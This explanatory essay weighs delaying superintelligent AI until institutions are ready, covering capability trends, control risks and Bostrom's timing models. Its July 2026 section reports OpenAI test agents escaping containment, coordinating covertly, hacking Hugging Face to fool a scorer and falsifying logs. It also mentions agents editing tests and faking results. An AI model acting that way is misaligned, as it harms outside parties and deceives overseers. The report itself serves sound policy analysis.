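# Should superintelligent AI be delayed until institutions are ready, and what would readiness require?

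## What exactly would be delayed, and what would count as being ready?

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. No company has announced such a system, but several are trying to build one. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and some of the developers have argued over whether that work should wait until laws, inspectors and public institutions can cope with the result. People who favor a delay often disagree about what to delay. Some would stop the training of new systems, while others would only delay their sale. They disagree just as much about what has to be in place first.

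Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI roughly able to do the intellectual work that people do. Authors differ on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". A law against superintelligence needs a measurement that an inspector could use to tell whether a company had built it, and neither definition contains one.

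A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on large numbers of specialised chips, and the processing power they use is called compute. Chips and power supplies are physical things that inspectors can count, which is why OpenAI's leaders thought tracking compute and energy might make international oversight workable. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

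The last term, recursive self-improvement, means AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. It ranges from a model finding bugs in the code that will train the next model to a model choosing the research direction and running the whole project without people. Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI is about how far along that range the companies are.

### Training, internal use and release

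A delay could apply to training a model, using it within the company, or releasing it. After training, the company first tests the model and soon afterwards uses it to write software and run experiments. Release comes last, when the public gets the model as a paid service or as files to download.

A rule that delays only a model's release would not affect training or internal use, where models can already pose risks. Axios describes two cases from 2026 in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In April, the AI company Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and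 broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Because the break-ins happened during OpenAI's own testing, a ban on selling the model would not have prevented them.

The gap widens once AI helps to build AI. Suppose a regulator forbids a company to release a model until it passes an inspection that takes a year. The company can spend that year using the model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and then use the successor in the same way. When the inspector approves the original model, the company already has a model two generations ahead, and society has spent the year preparing for the older one. A release rule still indirectly restrains development to some extent, because a company that cannot sell a model earns nothing from it and may struggle to pay for the next training run. The strength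 of this restraint depends on how long investors will wait for a return.

A rule on training would cover every later stage too, but regulators would have to act on forecasts, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. If they regulated internal use instead, they could use tests of the finished model. However, almost everything such a rule governs happens on private computers, where outsiders see only what the company chooses to show them.

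### Kinds of restraint and kinds of readiness

A pause is a temporary halt to building or releasing more capable AI. The best-known proposal for one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow but lets development go on. OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the main developers might agree on a maximum yearly rate of growth. A release gate allows a model to be released to the public only after it meets stated conditions, such as an outside laboratory's finding that it gives no serious help to people planning cyberattacks. Prohibition bans building superintelligence altogether, but it can include conditions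 for lifting the ban, as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence does.

These measures differ in whether and how they end. A pause can expire, while pacing has no natural end. A release gate or a conditional prohibition stays in place until somebody judges that its conditions are met, so its effect depends mostly on what the conditions are and who judges them.

The 2023 letter combined the two approaches by setting a period of delay and listing work to do during it. Laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, open to outside audit, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is technical readiness, meaning enough evidence that a particular system is safe and controllable. The letter separately called for developers and policymakers to work together on new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of compute,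 a system of auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption that AI would cause. These measures, along with international agreements and public consent, make up institutional readiness.

Either kind of readiness can exist without the other. A company might prove that its system does what its operators want in a country with no law on who may operate it or for what purposes. Or a country might have a well-staffed regulator but no scientific method for telling a safe model from one that merely behaves well in tests. Six months was also a short time for the letter's second list, since new agencies and liability law usually take years to establish. The letter did not explain how anyone would decide when those institutions and laws were good enough.

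### From open letter to policy question

More than 31,000 people have signed the letter, but the laboratories continued their work. Two months after it appeared, OpenAI's leaders accepted part of its reasoning, proposing the growth limit and an international authority that could inspect systems, demand audits and restrict deployment. They rejected a halt. They argued that costs were falling, the number of developers was rising, and stopping would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway.

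For three years the idea stayed mostly with academics and campaigners, but in 2026 people inside the AI companies began asking for it too. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and disclosed at the same time that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. After the July break-ins, OpenAI paused parts of its model development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework to slow development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

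The US government was not persuaded. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubted the companies' sincerity, noting that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. His objection affects how much weight to give the calls for restraint, but it does not cast doubt on the incidents that prompted them, which the companies had little commercial reason to invent.

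### How fast AI is improving

Any case for delay depends on an estimate of how much time is left. The most widely cited measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers give models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rate each task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026 and finds that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. A press report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), describes the result more loosely, as tasks that take a person about a working week.

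Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. He found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Today's models are well past the easy range, so his result gives no reason to discount their recent progress as easy.

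A bigger limit is that the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, which METR's update also included. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, likewise found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result.

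Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. One extrapolation from METR's earlier trend estimated that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. OpenAI's central estimate from inside the company was about twelve minutes and Google's was about nine, so the extrapolated figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's own November figure is barely longer even though it uses the laxer 50% standard. Some may come from employees giving models tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam himself addresses. Even so, a gap that large is a reason not to read "27 hours" as "can replace an employee for three days".

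The most important measurement for a delay is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the companies' evidence on this conflicts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work. But on November 29 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also cites figures from the October report showing that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

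The two statements may disagree less than they seem to. Speeding up one part of a project does little for the whole if the other parts stay slow. If coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI cuts that time to nothing, the project still takes 70% as long, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Kavukcuoglu also seems to have used the term in a mild sense, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. The October report is stronger evidence because it is a formal assessment and the other statement comes from an interview, but in both cases Google is describing itself.

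Outside assessors from METR reached a more dramatic conclusion about Anthropic. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. Anthropic may be ahead of Google in this respect, or the two assessments may have measured different things. Nobody outside the companies can tell at present, which is a gap in institutional readiness.

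### If superintelligence does not arrive all at once

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt the assumption behind all of this, that there is a threshold to delay. They expect AI, like electricity, to be enormously important but slow to change the world, because people have to turn inventions into products and then reorganise their work around them. They consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In his slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the wide gap between a capable model and a useful product, and traces the path from language models to a code editor built on them, then to individuals making simple apps, and finally to software tailored to each person.

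On this view, neither a single date for letting superintelligence into the world nor a single test of readiness makes sense. The question is instead how quickly particular uses should spread in particular places, and whether courts, schools and employers can adjust as those uses spread. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Aalborg University, which teaches the essay to students of Danish AI policy, says a country can mostly adapt the rules it has if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional.

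Rapid progress on METR's tasks does not refute the view that AI is a normal technology, since that argument concerns what happens after invention. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that this view and its rival can each look almost tautological to the people who hold it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the normal technology view is probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that the right question is instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, and it answers yes.

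The harder problem for them is what happens inside the AI companies. Slow adoption protects society only from harms that depend on adoption, and OpenAI's agents broke into two firms before any customer was involved. AI developers also don't take decades to adopt their own inventions. The News International reports that at Google DeepMind, the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April 2026 to 91% in September.

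## Why wait for institutions at all?

Governments usually regulate a technology after it has done some harm, then improve the rules as they learn. People who want to treat superintelligence differently give four main reasons: a mistake could be permanent, AI advances faster than lawmaking, developers could lose control of what they build, and the first company or state to have superintelligence could gain overwhelming power. Each reason could be right even if the others are wrong, and each calls for different preparations. For example, better safety research makes a loss of control less likely, but it doesn't restrain a government whose AI obeys every order.

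### Mistakes that nobody could correct

An AI company can withdraw a faulty model and retrain it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a sufficiently capable system could prevent this. It could behave well during training and act on other goals only after it had copied itself and compromised the means of shutting it down. Some failures could be permanent even if AI systems did what they were told. For instance, the first country to exploit the Solar System's resources on a large scale might gain a lead that no other country could close.

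The argument for delay also assumes that waiting makes such failures less likely. If it does, waiting has an advantage over going ahead, because a government can end a delay that proves pointless but nobody can undo a takeover.

The best objection is that delay does permanent harm too. If safe superintelligence would cure most diseases, the deaths those diseases cause during the delay can't be undone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Since both building and waiting can cause irreversible losses, deciding how long to wait requires estimating how fast the danger falls and how many people die in the meantime. Irreversibility is also no more a reason to wait for laws and agencies than to wait for better safety research.

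### AI moves faster than lawmaking

One reason to wait is that AI is advancing faster than institutions can respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass one law.

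MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the gap to grow much wider. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In their model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over ten years, or roughly double every year. They estimated in 2025 that AI's research capacity was on course to grow at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% for human research. Even if AI's growth slowed to fivefold a year once it had caught up with human researchers, its capacity would increase ten-million-fold over a decade. Drug trials and physics experiments would still take time, but they think the margin is wide enough to allow for these delays.

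To show how such a pace would affect decisions, they imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The faster pace would be a problem because not everything would speed up equally. People would still think at their usual speed, and legislatures would still meet on their usual calendar.

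Lawmakers who legislate early may regulate the wrong things. Amodei himself raises this problem, citing the point, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic has run into the problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He says a fixed list of requirements can easily direct 95% of the company's compliance work to things that matter little while leaving out some of the biggest risks.

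This is a strong objection to halting AI early to write a complete set of rules, because officials would learn little about systems that nobody had built. It is weaker against slower progress, which would give officials longer to study each model before the next one arrived. Amodei has moved toward favoring slower progress. Anthropic at first backed only disclosure laws, and in June he called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to slow the growth of capabilities. A slowdown might suit a company already near the front, but he gave two reasons that anyone can check against other evidence: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July.

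### Losing control

Developers would lose control if an AI system pursued goals they had never intended and nobody could stop it. People who worry about this assume that advanced systems will pursue goals, that developers cannot yet ensure those goals are the intended ones, and that a system cleverer than its overseers could hide any mismatch. Developers currently train models to avoid behaviour that human raters mark as bad, a method that fails once the raters can no longer recognise bad behaviour.

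Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most extreme version of this view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with present methods would kill every human being. They would nonetheless consider it a tragedy if humanity never created superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they respond to the objection that delay causes deaths. They say that a rogue superintelligence would kill the same sick people its supporters hope to save, and that ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools and even brain preservation would give those people better odds. They add that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

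Their reply works only if disaster is very likely. If the chance of disaster were one in ten, superintelligence would probably save many of the sick, and some of them would die if it were delayed.

The case for delay does not, however, depend on Yudkowsky and Soares being right. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and expects two years of research to halve it. By that estimate, waiting two years would reduce the chance of killing everyone by five percentage points. A short delay can be less useful if disaster is nearly certain. If present methods are bound to fail and two more years would not produce better ones, a two-year pause would only postpone the deaths. This helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban rather than a short pause.

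In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that safe development depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop each new level of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a particular step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it. His argument should matter even to people who expect researchers to solve alignment.

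Suppose a company could finish its next model in six months but would need eighteen months to make it safe. Good risk evaluation would reveal the one-year gap, and faster safety research might narrow it, but the company would have to delay the model to close the rest. Without that restraint, the safety problem could be fatal even though it was solvable. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but how much time those systems had would still matter.

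His main recommendation is to "build the brakes", which means creating the ability to slow down before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. He does not conclude that everyone should stop now. People who accept that some realistic futures require a slowdown, but oppose having any means of slowing down, are in effect planning to die in those futures. The brakes may also become harder to build. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to.

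Carlsmith also criticises some fellow advocates of restraint for talking as though even a 1% risk would justify it, or for demanding something close to formal proof of safety before anyone lifts it. He objects that a long delay prolongs humanity's exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Sceptics can accept this reasoning and still doubt its starting point, because nobody has built a system able to seize control. Until the summer of 2026, documented cases of models cheating on tasks typically involved a single agent, which might edit the tests it had to pass, but the July break-ins involved hundreds of agents.

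### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems in which an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. One model was an unreleased prototype, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company ran both without the safeguards it uses in its public products. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning than customers get. A few of the problems may have been impossible to solve.

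OpenAI published its own findings in August and invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Three of their researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of them summarised the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal file system. They sent more than 70,000 messages in under a week, and 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

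Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their logged reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Early news coverage described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the investigators found that within hours of first making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any ExploitGym problem. Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained such false output, although the examples they saw were simple tests and easy to spot.

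OpenAI did not notice any of this in time. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On July 20, OpenAI finally found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, judged in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that within about another six months, the best agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also suspected that there might be no clearer warning, because later agents might cover their tracks better. A reader of her essay suggested a milder interpretation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and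 concealment turned out to be useful.

The records better support the milder interpretation of the agents' motives. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. The investigators' findings do not show that any AI wanted power for its own sake, and the experiment does not show how the same models would have behaved with normal safeguards. But the argument about loss of control requires only that a system pursue the wrong goal effectively while its overseers fail to notice, which happened on a small scale in July. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than these, could do catastrophic damage.

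This was not an isolated lapse. When METR called for better investigations, it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Power for whoever has it first

If researchers solve alignment, the danger that people will use AI to seize power gets worse. Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that obedient AI could do those jobs and so remove one of the oldest checks on rulers. They expect this threat to arrive before any takeover by AI itself, because an AI system can seize power more easily with help from people who already have some. Amodei has the same fear about companies,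 including AI companies, and cites the East India Company, which acquired some of the powers of a state.

The prospect of superintelligent AI could itself be dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what rival states might do if they came to believe that American AI would dramatically shift the balance of power. Even if mistaken, that belief could make them more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. Proof that the system was safe and controllable would not reassure them, since they would fear a system that the United States could control. Limits on its use that other countries could check might help.

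Enforcing a delay also takes power, an objection Carlsmith lists among his central concerns. An authority strong enough to stop AI development across the world would itself be worth capturing, and democracies that slowed down alone might lose their lead to authoritarian states. He is less worried about national regulators, because an agency can approve or block AI systems without owning any, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. Fear of concentrated power therefore supports national regulators of this kind more than a single world authority.

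### What could be left for superintelligence to solve?

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many problems besides loss of control and the seizure of power. Faster research could produce new biological weapons and swarms of insect-sized drones that are much cheaper to build than to defend against. AI could flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods. Governments would have to decide who may claim resources in space and whether some AI systems deserve legal rights, without knowing whether any are conscious.

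A sceptic can answer that only alignment needs attention now and these other problems can wait. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make the other problems irrelevant, while an aligned one will solve them better than people could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. But they think the sceptic's argument fails when a problem arrives, or the chance to solve it disappears, before superintelligence can help.

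| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technology that reshapes people's preferences | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, when good AI advice is available |
| People seizing power with the help of AI | No | They could succeed first and then control the superintelligence |
| New biological weapons | No | They could arrive before AI that can defend against them |
| An agreement between rivals to share power | No | The winner has no reason to share after winning |
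| Rules for settling other star systems | Partly | Countries could agree now to hold off and settle the details later |

The agreement to share power is the clearest example. Suppose a country thinks it has a 20% chance of winning a race that would give the winner everything. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources gives it the same expected share but removes the 80% chance of ending up with nothing, so a cautious country would prefer it. Rivals can make that bargain only while none of them knows who will win.

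Other preparations take a long time. Countries often need years to negotiate a treaty, political terms last for years, and leaders need time to learn a new field. Superintelligence might not speed up any of these much. It could draft an excellent treaty, but countries would still have to consent to it. The sceptic also has to specify whose interests an "aligned" system serves, because a system that reliably serves its owner will solve the problems its owner cares about.

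All this is a good argument for preparing early, but not yet for delaying AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest that starting the period of rapid AI progress sooner might help by spreading the change over more years. Delay is justified only if the preparations can't be ready in time at the present pace. That is plausible for new treaties and agencies, given how fast METR's measurements are rising, but much less so for quicker measures, such as letting officials use advanced AI in their work.

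### Learning from a technology in use

Institutions are never fully ready for a new technology. Aviation rules grew out of crashes, and no committee could have written them before people flew. On this view, a government that waits for complete readiness will wait forever and learn very little, so the safest course is to release AI in small steps and let society deal with each problem while it is still minor.

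OpenAI and its critics have argued about how cautiously to release models since 2019, when the company introduced GPT-2. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had accused the company that year of "rewriting history" about the GPT-2 launch. He thought a new company statement on safety favored releasing models unless somebody had indisputable evidence of immediate danger. Both sides could accept gradual release, but they disagreed about whether a developer must show that the next step is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous.

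Learning from mistakes also requires that society survive the mistake, that somebody notice it, and that the lesson take effect before a more capable system repeats it. The July incident easily met the first requirement. It met the second because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI eventually traced it to its own agents. The third is still uncertain. OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring and strengthened the isolation of models under test. But the investigators' agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly during a single week, and Greenblatt notes that the planned fixes were outside its scope.

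## How long a delay would be worth its cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions more people would die for each year of delay. But roughly eight billion people are alive, so a year of delay that made human extinction one percentage point less likely would save about 80 million lives on average.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to weigh the deaths that occur during a delay against the added safety. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. An impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might ever live, can favor a delay several times as long.

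### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately, meaning putting it into use at full scale, with never launching it. He estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone at once, and that after a successful one, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average.

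If the chance of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below 97%. The break-even risk is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times the 40 years at stake. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure leaves out the option of waiting, so it does not mean that anyone should launch at such odds. In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient might still postpone the operation for a month if a better surgeon would be available then.

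### When to stop waiting

Bostrom's next model adds that option. In it, researchers make the system safer as time passes, but some people die before the launch. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 50% and falls by about a tenth of its current level each year.

When the risk is 50%, waiting another year cuts it by about five percentage points. That adds 70 years of expected life (5% of 1,400), plus the year itself, for a gain of 71 years. In this model, a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Someone who dies loses a 50% chance of 1,400 more years, or 700 expected years, so the expected loss from waiting is 17.5 years (2.5% of 700). Waiting is clearly better at this level of risk. As the risk falls, each further year of delay reduces it by less, and a person who dies waiting loses more expected life.

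| Risk if launched today | Expected years gained by waiting one more year | Expected years lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71 | 17.5 | Wait |
| 19.4% | 28 | 28 | Equal |
| 10% | 15 | 31.5 | Launch |

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), g the rate at which the risk falls, and p the risk that remains. Gains and losses are equal when

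g × p/m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g)

With g at 10% a year, p is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 9.5 years to fall to that level. Bostrom derives the same formula in an appendix by finding the launch date that maximises expected life-years. He takes "10% a year" to mean that a tenth of the remaining risk disappears each year, a continuous rate of 10.5%. That lowers the stopping point to 18.6% and the wait to 9.4 years, the figure in his published results.

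The best wait is longest when safety improves at a middling pace. For a starting risk of 50%, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

When progress is very slow, waiting buys too little safety to justify the deaths. When it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. The wait also depends on the starting risk. With the risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and there is no reason to wait at all from 5%. (One published entry is wrong. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the paper lists 14.3 years, but its own formula gives about 31.)

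If delay does not reduce the risk at all, the rule again gives the original threshold of 97%, and any launch with a lower risk should go ahead immediately.

### Which assumptions matter most

Bostrom then adds three refinements. The table uses the same example, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait | Risk at launch |
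|---|---|---|
| None (life-years only) | 9.4 years | 19% |
| People value future years less, at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting the future lengthens the delay worth accepting, because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries away. A better life after launch increases that benefit and shortens the delay. If life would be much better, discounting shortens the delay instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the improvement soon. Risk aversion lengthens the delay. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so they want better odds than a calculation based on average years of life would suggest.

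With the 3% discount rate and risk falling by a tenth each year, launching immediately is never the best choice if the current risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterwards. A better future also means a greater loss if the launch fails, so it is still worth waiting for the risk to fall.

These refinements change the answer by only a few years, but the size of the medical benefit can matter much more. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the risk would have to fall to about 7% before launch, which would take 20 years. But beyond a certain point, extra lifespan hardly matters. Even if people could live forever, the acceptable risk at launch would rise only from 19.4% to 20%. Critics who call the 1,400-year figure arbitrary have a good objection to the 97% result, but a weaker one to the nine-year wait, unless they think the true benefit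 would be small.

The assumed death rate before launch is a more serious problem, because it overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Applied to eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are far from old age, so most of their deaths will come decades from now. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the formula gives a stopping point of about 7% and a wait of 20 years. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is somewhere between 9 and 20 years.

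Medical progress without superintelligence would further reduce the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that a treatment five years away would slow age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year wait would then carry less risk of death than a 10-year wait does now. He does not estimate how likely such cases are, and his main results assume that no such treatment arrives. Someone who expects ordinary biological research, or AI tools well short of superintelligence, to slow ageing within a few decades should favor a longer delay than those results suggest.

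### If future generations count

On the impersonal view, a person's death during the wait is still a loss, but a tiny one compared with the loss of every future generation. Bostrom leaves this view for later work, though a footnote describes a simple model of it that Binder published in 2021. The aim in that model is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with safe superintelligence. The only reason not to wait is the yearly chance, h, that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

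An extra year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by g × p. It also puts the existing chance of success, 1 − p, at risk from other catastrophes, for a loss of h × (1 − p). The two are equal when

p = h/(h + g)

If h is 0.1% and g is again 10%, the stopping point is about 1%, compared with 19% on the person-affecting view. A 50% risk takes about 39 years to fall to 1%. The next table compares three launch dates under both models' assumptions.

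| Launch date | Expected remaining life of a person alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.5 years | About 900 years | 80% |
| After 39 years | About 545 years | 95% |

Delaying the launch from 9.5 years to 39 raises humanity's chance of survival by 15 percentage points, but reduces the expected years of people alive today by about two-fifths. People who agree on every forecast in the table could still choose different dates because they disagree about how much people not yet born matter.

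In the table, people alive today also seem to do better with an immediate launch, at a 50% chance of extinction, than with a 39-year wait, but only because the inflated death rate means 62% of them would die during the wait. If half of them lived to see the launch, which is a cautious assumption given actual death rates, the long wait would be better for them.

The 39-year figure is also sensitive to h, which nobody knows. If h, the yearly chance of some other extinction-level catastrophe, were 1%, the stopping point would be 9% and the wait 17 years. A government that feared defeat by a rival as much as extinction would in effect use a higher h, and so would accept a more dangerous launch than humanity as a whole should.

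Neither model distinguishes much between the kinds of world that might survive. Binder's assigns the same value to every future with safe superintelligence. In Bostrom's, failure means human extinction, so a dictatorship that kept everyone alive would count as a success, although he could give life under it a low value. Suppose instead that a failed launch led to 1,400 years of tyranny for everyone, as bad as the good outcome is good. The break-even risk in the now-or-never choice would drop from 97% to 49%, and the best wait in the main example would grow from 9.5 years to about 16.

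Both models assume that the risk falls at a given rate, whatever institutions do. A new regulator or treaty would justify extra waiting only if it made the risk fall faster or prevented harms that the models leave out, such as tyranny.

### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Under the assumptions so far, a year of safety research is equally productive whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and have to guess which safety methods will still work. Once it exists, they can test the real system in confined settings and use its abilities in their own research. He therefore expects a burst of progress as soon as AGI arrives, followed by diminishing returns.

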